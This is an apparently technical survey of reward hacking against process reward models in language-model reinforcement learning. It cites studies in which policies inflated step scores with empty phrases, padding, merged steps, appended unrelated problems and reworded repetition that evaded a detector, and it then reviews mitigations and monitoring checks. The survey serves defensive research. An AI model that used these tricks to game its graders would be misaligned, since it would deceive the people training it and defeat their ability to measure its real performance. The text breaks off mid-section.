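Suppose a solution has five steps, the third is wrong, and the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The policy could fix the mistake. It could also leave the mistake and add ten trivial steps, such as "96 is a whole number", which score 0.9 each. Or it could replace the solution with one harmless sentence, such as "Let's think about this carefully", which scores 0.95.

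| Trace | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Mistake fixed, five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Mistake kept, ten trivial steps added | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| One empty sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When step scores are summed, fixing the mistake adds 0.7 to the total and padding adds 9. When they are averaged, padding raises the score two thirds as much as fixing the mistake does. The minimum and the product don't reward padding. But the empty sentence scores higher than the corrected solution under every formula except the sum.

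Any single number hides some differences between traces. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when rewards for different qualities of an answer are combined, training treats two answers with the same combined reward identically, even if they behave quite differently. Similarly, five mediocre steps scored 0.76 each can have the same mean as four good steps and a wrong one.

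When a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, random scoring errors accumulate over the trace, as they do when every step has to pass. If the PRM gives a low score to one correct step in ten, a correct eight-step solution avoids a low score only 43% of the time. The same solution written as a single step avoids one 90% of the time, if the PRM is just as reliable on that longer step. A policy can therefore raise its expected score by merging steps, without getting better at the task. When the trace's score is the mean of its step scores, a correct solution has the same expected score however many steps it has.

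### Summed and minimum scores in training

Reinforcement learning can also credit each step separately. The usual method credits a step with its *return*, the sum of the scores from that step to the end. In the original solution, the returns are 3.8, 2.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.9, so the incorrect third step gets more credit than the correct fifth step. Training subtracts a baseline from these returns, but a step's credit still depends on how many steps follow it.

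Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a different rule, which they call PURE. The return of a step is the lowest score from that step onward, and steps after the worst one get 0. In practice, they approximate the minimum by adding up weighted scores wᵢ × rᵢ, where

wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they chose, padding the original solution raises its result only from 0.203 to 0.209. At T = 1, the formula behaves more like a mean, and padding raises the result from 0.67 to 0.81.

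They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels. It scored an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than an earlier PRM trained on the same labels. They then trained three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems with different rewards. A verified outcome reward checked the final answer against a known one. A second set-up used only the PRM, and a third added the verified reward on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems:

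| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verified outcomes | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, minimum, with 10% verified | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

When the reward used the minimum step score, the PRM worked about as well as verified rewards, which are based on known answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the policies that used the PRM reached the accuracy of verified rewards in about 30% as many updates, though this saving doesn't count the cost of the human labels. When the reward used summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, with or without verified rewards. By update 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below that of the untrained model.

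The benefit of the extra verified rewards is less certain than it appears from the table. Nearly all of the four-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. The average gain on the other four tests was 0.6 points. The other two policies gained two and three points, spread more evenly across the tests. Each figure also comes from the best checkpoint from training, so the table doesn't show any later decline.

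When the process reward model (PRM) was the only reward, using the minimum step score delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. In the plotted run, the PRM's reward climbed at update 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

### Planning, merging and empty answers

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of gaming. In one, the policy was trained on summed scores and planned without solving the problem. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and never substituted any numbers. Some planning and checking helps a model reason, but here it replaced the reasoning. A plan contains little that can be wrong, so it tends to score well, while this PRM gives wrong calculations negative scores. Training on the sum therefore makes planning more likely and calculation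 less likely.

In a variant of PURE, the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step because the baseline subtracted the average score per step for every step in a solution. Suppose the weighted scores of every solution add up to 0.8, and the average is 0.16 per step. A one-step solution ends with 0.64, a five-step one with 0, and a ten-step one with −0.8. Blank lines marked the steps for the PRM, so the policy stopped writing them. Calculating the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length, removed this incentive.

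The most common kind of reward hacking in the runs with only a PRM was an empty or irrelevant answer, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, and the score can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this behavior inevitable with current PRMs when they are the only source of reward.

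Verified rewards didn't prevent every failure either. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy suddenly began to write long, repetitive solutions. Some still earned the verified reward because they ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating these solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

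A medical experiment supports the case against using the mean step score as the reward. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, using a medical PRM's scores instead of the known answers. When the reward was the minimum step score, average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer reached only 67.1%. With the mean step score, the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell.

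Their method also gives zero reward to any trace from which a program can't extract an answer. This rule removes the reward that the minimum alone would give the empty sentence in the table above. A policy could still write one vague step and then pick an option, but the researchers didn't report that behavior. The good result therefore applies to the minimum and the answer requirement used together, over 10 passes through the questions. With longer training, the policy might still have found a way around both.

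### Splitting and merging steps

In PURE, the PRM outputs a number for each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a PRM that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step right or wrong, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. To label its training data without people or answer keys, they had a language model check each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step. The voted labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

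They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using this PRM and several reward formulas. The simplest formula ignored the step marks and rewarded only the PRM's final verdict. Training with it gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the known answers. A coin-flip reward left accuracy about the same, which is a useful check because random rewards improved a similar Qwen model in another study, as noted earlier.

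The formulas that used the step marks changed how the policy divided up its work:

| Reward formula | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0.4 × share of steps marked right + 0.6 × verdict | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Verdict, but without reinforcing wrong steps in approved solutions or penalizing right steps in rejected ones | Write ever more steps, unless the reward penalized step count |
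| Verdict plus step rewards of ±1 divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution in one step, unless the reward penalized this |

With the first formula, the policy solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of steps marked right rises from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of steps marked right, and the division turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. The policy then gets as strong a push toward splitting steps as it would otherwise get toward a right answer.

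With the second formula, longer solutions also made the PRM less reliable. It marked few steps wrong in them, so the rule meant to single out wrong steps rarely applied. This formula still gave the best accuracy on three of the benchmarks, at 44.0% compared with about 41% for the verdict alone. Step marks can therefore be useful if the formula doesn't reward the number of steps.

The third formula instead favors fewer steps. A single approved step earns 1, but if there are ten, each earns 0.1. The policy put its entire solution between a single pair of step markers. The PRM still tried to divide the text into steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

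Even the verdict alone was easy to game until the researchers added format checks. The policy attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated one that it could solve, and the PRM scored the appended problem instead and returned full marks. The training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and test accuracy later fell to nearly zero. The final reward required exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

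### High scores with almost no right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show how far a PRM's scores can diverge from true accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, using one of two PRMs as the only reward. The first, a Skywork PRM, estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score on the last step. The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, identifies the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

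With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

- Untrained policy: 0.246
- Trained policy: 0.641
- Trained policy, rephrased: 0.472

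Training had raised the average score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. This part of the gain evidently depended on wording. Rephrasing could also have lowered the scores for other reasons, but in a separate test with a larger Skywork PRM, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average. The remaining 57% of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a policy could also raise its score with content that looks sound but isn't, such as more detailed but mistaken calculations.

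With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and then stopped. It learned this sentence, the same empty one shown in the first table, through ordinary training. The researchers also searched directly for token strings that inflate scores. The strings they found worked well on the smallest PRM but poorly on the larger ones.

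These runs are a severe test because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems at the start, which leaves few right solutions for any reward to reinforce. In the growth formula from the previous section, the accuracy of honest answers is then near zero, so training favors almost any trigger. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one problem solved. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train the same policy with verified answers, so it isn't clear how much it could have learned from a perfect reward. The experiment clearly shows that the PRMs gave high scores to bad output, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a policy that can already solve half of its problems.

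PRMs can fail even in that easier setting. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM rewarded whole solutions to grade-school problems.

### Human labels and a model's own judgments

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better labels would not necessarily make a PRM like PURE's, which learned from human labels, harder to game. The paper compares two PRMs built from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels, while the unsupervised one used no labels.

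The researchers placed a "+" after each step before a possible first error and a "−" after the error, then measured the probability the language model assigned to these marks. They scored about 13 solutions together, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. The PRM then learned to predict error positions that made the marks in the whole batch probable.

The unsupervised PRM was not very accurate when measured against human labels. On the PRM800K solutions it was trained on, it located 33% of the errors and accepted 65% of the correct solutions. On ProcessBench, its average F1 was about 48, roughly nine points below that of PURE's PRM.

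The researchers then used PURE's code and its minimum formula to train the same three policies, with three runs for each combination. The table averages their published accuracy scores on MATH-500 and two other tests. An asterisk marks results from the last checkpoint before gaming in at least one run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes | 47.7% | 52.6% | 43.2% |
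| Supervised PRM | Gamed too soon to test | Gamed too soon to test | 45.8%* |
| Supervised PRM, with 10% verified | 47.2%* | Gamed too soon to test | 46.5%* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6%* | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Unsupervised PRM, with 10% verified | 48.2%* | 54.1% | 47.2% |

All three policies gamed the supervised PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so within 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy after several hundred. Each policy ended up writing empty or extremely short answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding verified rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this, and in one run with the smallest policy, the gaming began earlier with these rewards than without them.

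The unsupervised PRM resisted gaming for longer. Both Math policies finished their 532 updates without signs of gaming. Qwen2.5-7B gamed it after about 100 updates, but more mildly, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that the absolute value gives two cases, listed them and stopped, and the PRM scored this response 0.99.

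### Why the results differ from PURE's

In PURE, a PRM trained on human labels worked well with Qwen2.5-Math-7B for more than 200 updates, and for longer when some verified rewards were added. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, a PRM trained on the same labels failed with the same policy in fewer than 50 updates, with or without verified rewards. Both teams used the minimum step score and nearly the same code.

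The learning rate may explain part of the difference. In the runs with only a PRM, Gadetsky and colleagues used twice PURE's rate, so each update could move the policy further. But both teams used the same rate in the runs that added verified rewards, where the results conflict just as strongly. The PRMs also differ. PURE started from a model specialized in mathematics and updated all its weights, while Gadetsky and colleagues started from a general model and updated only a small set of added weights. Even PRMs trained on the same labels can score an empty answer differently, because no label covers one.

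A rough calculation shows why verified rewards on a tenth of the problems might be enough to cancel the advantage of empty answers under one PRM but not another. Suppose honest solutions get an average minimum score of 0.4 and are right 70% of the time. If the PRM scores an empty answer at 0.65, a policy that gives empty answers gains 0.25 on every problem. Losing the verified reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems lowers its average reward by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so it still gains overall. The developer would need verified rewards on about 36% of the problems, or would have to give them more weight. If the PRM scored the empty answer at 0.45 instead, the gain would be only 0.05, and a tenth would be enough.

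PURE's claim that a few verified answers reduce gaming probably holds for some PRMs, but a developer can't rely on it. The share of verified answers needed depends on how highly the PRM scores the policy's best shortcut, and nobody knows that score until the shortcut appears during training.

Gadetsky and colleagues suspected that the labels affected the gaming. To check, they had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions, trained a new PRM on those labels in the ordinary supervised way, and used the new PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote a complete solution as one long step, much as in the variant of PURE with the faulty baseline. They conclude that the labels, more than the training method, determine which kind of gaming occurs.

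This is informative because the two supervised PRMs differ only in their labels. But the labels differ in many ways, including how often they mark a step wrong and on which kinds of steps. The human labels aren't necessarily worse, because the unsupervised labels may give lower scores to empty text only as a side effect of how the language model rates plausible error positions. The researchers say they haven't fully explained the difference.

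### Label errors, formulas and unfamiliar outputs

Several of these comparisons hold the PRM fixed and change only the formula. In PURE, training collapsed at update 25 under the sum but lasted until update 270 under the minimum. Fan and colleagues saw accuracy fall under the mean and rise under the minimum. In ScalePRM, the model wrote more and more steps under one formula and only a single step under another. The labels were the same in each comparison, so the formula strongly affects how soon gaming starts and what form it takes.

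A policy can exploit step scores even when the labeler is perfect. A response that only promises to solve the problem step by step contains no error, so a perfect labeler marks it right. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems without a wrong step, and every failed attempt contains at least one. If the reward is the lowest step score, honest attempts receive 0.4 on average, while the promise always receives 1. More accurate step labels don't fix this, because a response can contain no wrong steps and still not solve the problem.

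Other shortcuts depend on outputs that are rare or absent in the PRM's training data. PRM800K contains attempts at mathematics problems rather than birthday greetings, and Cheng and colleagues note that its solutions don't include endless repetition. Such outputs score highly because of how the PRM generalizes to unfamiliar text, so correcting the existing labels might not change their scores. The problem also grows during reinforcement learning, as the policy's outputs become less like the solutions the PRM was trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that the PRM becomes less accurate over this period if developers don't update it.

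Label errors are a more plausible explanation for the 43% that Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style, since a PRM could learn from its labels to favor certain wording. But they didn't examine the labels, so the preference could equally have come from the PRM's underlying language model or its training method.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, did vary how they made the labels. They sampled 16 rollouts from each step and compared the usual soft and hard labels with one of their own, which lies between the two. If a share c of the rollouts succeeds, their label is

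r = (1/η) × log(1 − c + c × e^η)

With two successes in 16 attempts and η set to 2, the soft label is 0.125, the new label is 0.29 and the hard label is 1. A separate PRM was trained on each kind of label. Each PRM picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, and the policy was fine-tuned on its choices. A Mistral model that began at 28.6% on MATH reached 30.4% with soft labels, 31.5% with hard labels and 32.5% with the new labels.

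All three versions therefore helped, and the labeling method made a difference of about two points. But the policy wrote its solutions once, before the PRM chose among them, so it could not find a shortcut in one round and develop it in the next. The results therefore provide little evidence about gaming. The labels also differ in what they measure, not just in how often they are wrong.

No published study seems to vary only the error rate of step labels, train a PRM at each rate, and then train policies on its scores. For final answers, Plesner and colleagues varied the share of reversed rewards, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) varied the share of wrong reference answers. Their results don't carry over directly to step labels, because the policy is trained on a PRM's scores, not on the labels themselves. The PRM may average out random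 label errors or add errors of its own.

Rahman and colleagues came close to such a study. They trained PRMs on step labels from a single check and from a vote of 16, and the two PRMs differed by about six points of F1. But they trained policies only with the better PRM. Running the same reinforcement learning with the other PRM would have shown whether noisier labels make gaming start earlier or only slow learning.

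A fuller experiment would make several versions of PRM800K with a known share of labels flipped, either at random or only on steps with a certain style. It would train a PRM on each version, starting from the same language model, and then use each PRM to train the same policy twice, once with the mean step score as the reward and once with the minimum. It would also train one more PRM on clean labels plus empty, repetitive and off-topic answers marked as failures. If unfamiliar outputs are the main cause of the empty answers, this PRM should prevent them, while cleaning the ordinary labels should make little difference.

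## Limiting and detecting the gaming of step scores

Developers can't tell in advance which unfamiliar outputs a PRM will overrate, so some training methods limit how much reward a mistaken step score can bring. Checks during training can show whether the policy is exploiting mistaken scores anyway.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from verified rewards when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only in that case. If a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones, training uses the verified rewards alone. All-wrong groups were common for the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which got no right answers on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through them.

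On these problems, a step's credit is its return (the summed scores from that step onward), which training normalizes across all the steps in the group, as GRPO does with rewards. The researchers compared this method with several others, including one whose whole reward was the product of the PRM's step scores:

| Reward for the 1.5B policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
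| Verified answers | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| PRM product on every problem | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| PRM product only when all answers are wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

The 71.1% and 31.2% that Gupta and Joshi cite come from this comparison. They are the final scores of two separately trained models, so they don't show one model's accuracy falling during training.

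Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average for the product reward from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's headline gain of about 20% over verified answers is an average of the relative gains on the six tests. The average gain is only 3.0 percentage points, and more than two thirds of it comes from AMC, a set of competition problems. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain is 1.6 points. That policy also didn't collapse when the PRM product was its whole reward (40.9%, against 42.0% for verified answers). Its size may have protected it, but training also updated only a small set of added weights in this larger policy, which limits how far it can change.

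The restriction works because a mistaken step score can only favor one wrong answer over another. If the policy writes an empty answer to a problem that some of its other attempts solve, the empty answer gets a below-average reward. The restriction would stop working if all eight attempts used a trick, because all of them would then be wrong and the PRM's scores would again determine which ones are reinforced.

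Summing the scores from each step onward could also reward padding. Suppose every step in two wrong solutions scores 0.9, and one solution has 5 steps while the other has 15. The average credit over the 20 steps is about 6.1. Training discourages all five steps of the short solution, which fall below that average, and encourages the first nine steps of the long one, which are above it. The researchers prove that a trick has no effect if it shifts or rescales every credit in the group equally. The proof doesn't cover a trick that is still spreading, because it appears in only some of the solutions.

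The PRM can help where verified answers give no signal. When the researchers trained the 1.5B policy only on 2,969 MATH problems it had failed, it scored 20.0% on MATH-500 with verified answers as the reward, 35.0% with VeriGate and 36.4% with the PRM product. The product reward had done badly on the full training set.

### Rewarding steps only when the answer is right

Other methods apply the opposite condition. In *StructReward* (2026), which trains models on problems with images, the reward is

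0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75C × P × (1 + 0.15K)

In the reward, F measures whether the response follows the format, C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, P measures how well the steps match a reference, and K checks that the last step agrees with the answer. If each term lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, regardless of its step score, and a right answer earns at least 0.25. A mistaken step score can therefore change the ranking among right solutions, but it can't rank a wrong solution above a right one.

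*H²R* (2026) tested such a condition on mathematical reasoning. Without it, 34.2% of wrong responses received high process scores. Accuracy was about 45.7% with the condition, 41.3% with a softer version and 39.1% without it. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the condition's lead may be only two or three problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, reports that rewarding good behavior only when the result was also correct stopped the gaming. It warns that the policy gets no signal if nearly every attempt fails. VeriGate uses a PRM to handle that case.

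A right answer can still follow from bad steps, so step rewards can be useful even when the answer is right. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions from a supplied text. Training on answers alone made the final answers more faithful to the text but the reasoning less faithful. Their method, FaithRL, uses a separate model to check whether the text supports each sentence of the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, every part of the reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1.

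The policy can game this reward by writing supported sentences that add nothing. FaithRL therefore reduces the reward when several sentences closely resemble the same earlier one, and it penalizes repeated phrases separately. It also cuts a trace at its first unsupported sentence, has the policy write a new continuation from the supported part, and compares the two continuations in training.

FaithRL raised the average answer accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 44.9% to 62.3%, while training on answers alone lowered it to 38.7%. In traces with correct answers on a set of news questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, as judged by a different model from the one that supplied the rewards. Without resampling, only 67.2% of the answers were faithful to the text, compared with 79.8% for the full method and 66.2% before training.

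Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 29 GPU hours with FaithRL, compared with 36 with ordinary GRPO, because FaithRL's traces became much shorter. But the checker tests only whether the text supports a sentence, so a trace can consist of supported sentences and still not justify the answer. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation relies partly on model judges.

### Tying each step to the final outcome

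Conditional reward modeling (CRM) changes how the PRM itself learns. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The probability that a solution is still on course after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards of a solution with T steps add up to log S(T). Training raises S(T) for solutions with right answers. For solutions with wrong answers, it lowers S(T) and raises the predicted probability that the solution went wrong at the labeled step.

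Every reward is zero or negative, so extra steps can't raise the total. If the scores of the five-step solution from the previous section (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9) are treated as values of 1 − h, its total is −2.03. Fixing the mistake raises the total to −0.53, while adding ten trivial steps at 0.9 lowers it to −3.08. The empty sentence, at 0.95, would still have the highest total, −0.05. CRM has to learn that such a sentence doesn't lead to a right answer, because the formula alone doesn't penalize it.

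An experiment supports this. Using the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores as the reward quickly made the policy's responses very short. The policy reached 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 77.8% for CRM.

All the reward models used the same *Math-Shepherd* training data, so differences in labels can't explain why some failed. With both an ordinary PRM and one that learns to rank steps, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policy wrote long, repetitive text. On one problem about a sequence, the policy completed most of the solution, made a mistake in the last line, and then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over.

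The CRM run stayed stable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% over six tests with CRM, 36.9% with the ordinary PRM, 42.2% with PURE's minimum score and 43.7% with verified answers. Nearly half of CRM's lead over verified answers comes from AIME 2024, where the CRM policy solved 13 of the 30 problems and the verified-answer policy solved 9. Adding verified answers to CRM raised its average to 49.7%.

The paper justifies CRM's reward with a reward-shaping theorem, which shows that certain added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, these added rewards must cancel out over the whole solution. CRM's rewards instead add up to log S(T), so without verified answers the policy still maximizes a model's estimate of success and could exploit errors in that estimate. CRM also treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, so its link to the outcome doesn't help detect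 a wrong step that a later step corrects.

### Tracking accuracy beside the step score

None of these designs rules out gaming, so the developer needs to check for it. The easiest reliable check to start with is to plot accuracy on held-out problems with known answers beside the average step score. A rising score with flat or falling accuracy is strong evidence of gaming. This pattern appeared in both the VeriGate and CRM experiments when an ordinary PRM supplied the whole reward. The check requires an answer key for a few hundred problems and the computing time to attempt them.

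Small declines in accuracy are hard to detect. At 40% accuracy on 500 problems, the 95% margin of error is about four points, which could hide the three-point fall over the first 40 updates in the earlier example of a spreading trigger. The share of wrong answers that get high scores is a more sensitive measure. It rises from 2% to 15% over the same period in that example, and 500 problems are more than enough to detect the change.

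Accuracy can't reveal invalid reasoning that ends in a right answer. For that, someone has to examine the steps.

### Auditing the policy's current outputs

Repeating the original audit on the original data is useless if the PRM hasn't changed, because the PRM will give the same steps the same scores and J will be the same. The audit needs new steps from the current policy, judged by people who don't see the scores.

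Suppose the audit before training covered 250 wrong steps and 500 right ones, and J was 0.70. After 200 updates, trusted accuracy has stopped rising, and the developer audits as many new steps. Reviewers notice that many of them begin with "Double-checking the arithmetic", so the developer separates those from the rest:

| Steps audited | Wrong steps that pass | Right steps rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
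| Old data, before and after | 50 of 250 | 50 of 500 | 0.70 |
| New outputs, all | 163 of 250 | 23 of 500 | 0.30 |
| New outputs without the phrase | 20 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 0.70 |
| New outputs with the phrase | 143 of 150 | 3 of 300 | 0.04 |

The PRM is as accurate as before on ordinary steps, but its scores barely separate correct steps from incorrect ones when the phrase is present. More than half of the policy's steps now contain the phrase.

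J can also fall without gaming, because an improving policy stops making obvious mistakes and the subtle ones that remain are harder for any PRM to catch. In that case, trusted accuracy should be rising, and no single phrase or style should account for the wrong steps that pass. Resubmitting the same steps without the phrase would show whether gaming caused this fall.

This check takes the most reviewer time of the routine checks. Finding 250 wrong steps can mean judging about 2,500, which takes each of two reviewers more than 40 hours at a minute a step. A first look can be much smaller, because even with 50 wrong steps, a false-positive rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 13 points and is still clearly above the original 20%.

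The audit also misses empty answers because they contain no wrong steps. Reviewers should therefore record whether each solution attempts the problem and reaches an answer.

### Watching step count and length

Response length is easy to log and makes empty answers easy to notice. The number of steps, the number of words per step and the share of responses without a final answer can reveal padding, merged steps and early stopping. The developer should watch for both increases and decreases in these measures, because policies have gamed PRMs with long solutions as well as short ones.

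Repetition is also simple to measure. Zhang and colleagues compute the share of two-word sequences in a response that are repeats, do the same for three-word sequences, and take the larger value. A five-word line written 20 times scores about 0.95. A policy that rewords the line each time would score much lower, and PURE's policy evaded a repetition detector in a similar way.

Changes in length can also have causes other than gaming. FaithRL's traces became much shorter as its answers improved. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the reasoning and the model's statistical distance from the starting model changed in similar ways whether or not the model was exploiting a loophole. An unusual length is therefore a reason to read some outputs, but a normal length is only weak evidence that the model isn't gaming the scores.

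### Rephrasing and rescoring

A developer who suspects that wording affects the scores can have a language model reword a few hundred solutions without changing the mathematics, then score both versions with the PRM. The solutions need to come from the current policy, because in tests by Tiwari and colleagues, rewording lowered the scores of a trained policy's solutions much more than those of ordinary ones.

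The opposite test keeps a solution's wording but changes something that should affect its score. Pairing each solution with a different problem should lower its score sharply. This typically lowered the Skywork PRM's score by about 0.8 but hardly affected the Qwen PRM's. When false assumptions were inserted into solutions, the Qwen PRM rejected some of the solutions outright but still gave many others high scores.

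Rescoring with a second PRM can reveal errors that rewording leaves in place. The VeriGate researchers did this for two policies that got fewer than 2% of answers right:

| Reward used in training | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from a second PRM |
|---|---|---|
| PRM product | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The product-trained policy scored much higher on the PRM it had trained against and much lower on the other PRM. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two policies. But the second PRM also has biases, so its higher score for VeriGate is weak evidence of better reasoning. Two PRMs trained on similar labels may also share the mistake that the policy is exploiting.

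These tests require one rewrite and a few extra scores per solution, which is much less work than human review. The rewriting model may accidentally fix or introduce errors, so someone should check a sample of the rewrites. The tests don't work on empty answers, which leave nothing to rephrase, and they will usually miss a mistaken argument that looks sound, because it will still look sound after rewording.

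### Measuring how early the reasoning earns its reward

A trace can also look reasonable even when the model's answer doesn't come from it. Wang and colleagues test for this by cutting the trace at several points and forcing the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, they sample five answers at each cut. They plot the average reward against the share of the trace before the cut, and call the area under this curve the TRACE score.

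Suppose an honest solution earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace. The area under this reward curve is 0.30. If the model is copying a leaked answer, the rewards might be 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.88. The researchers flag a response if its area is above the starting policy's average.

The researchers tested this with planted loopholes. In one, the right answer appeared at the start of a mathematics problem, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. On the first loophole, TRACE detected gaming in a 3-billion-parameter model with an F1 score close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. On programming problems with the solution in the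 prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a model that read the traces scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped to identify a loophole without using prior knowledge of it. The researchers grouped the responses by score, and a language model that compared the groups identified the problem numbers.

The rewards in these tests depended on final answers or on whether programs passed tests, and the method doesn't carry over directly to step scores. If a trace's reward is the minimum of its step scores, cutting the trace short can only keep the reward the same or raise it, so even an honest trace earns its reward early. A developer who uses a PRM should instead check the forced answers against known ones. That would show whether the policy needs its steps to reach the answer or writes them only for the PRM.

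TRACE can't assess a model that writes no reasoning, which happened with one small model on the programming problems. It is also unreliable when the answer is easy to guess, as in multiple choice, or when the model keeps reasoning long after it knows the answer. If the starting policy already exploits a loophole, the threshold will be too high. The method needs no human labels for the reasoning, but it needs many extra samples. With ten cuts and five answers at each, checking 200 traces takes 10,000 short completions.

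### Probing whether the model predicts the scorer

The last check is for signs that a model is learning what its scorer accepts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs against incomplete tests with three planted loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

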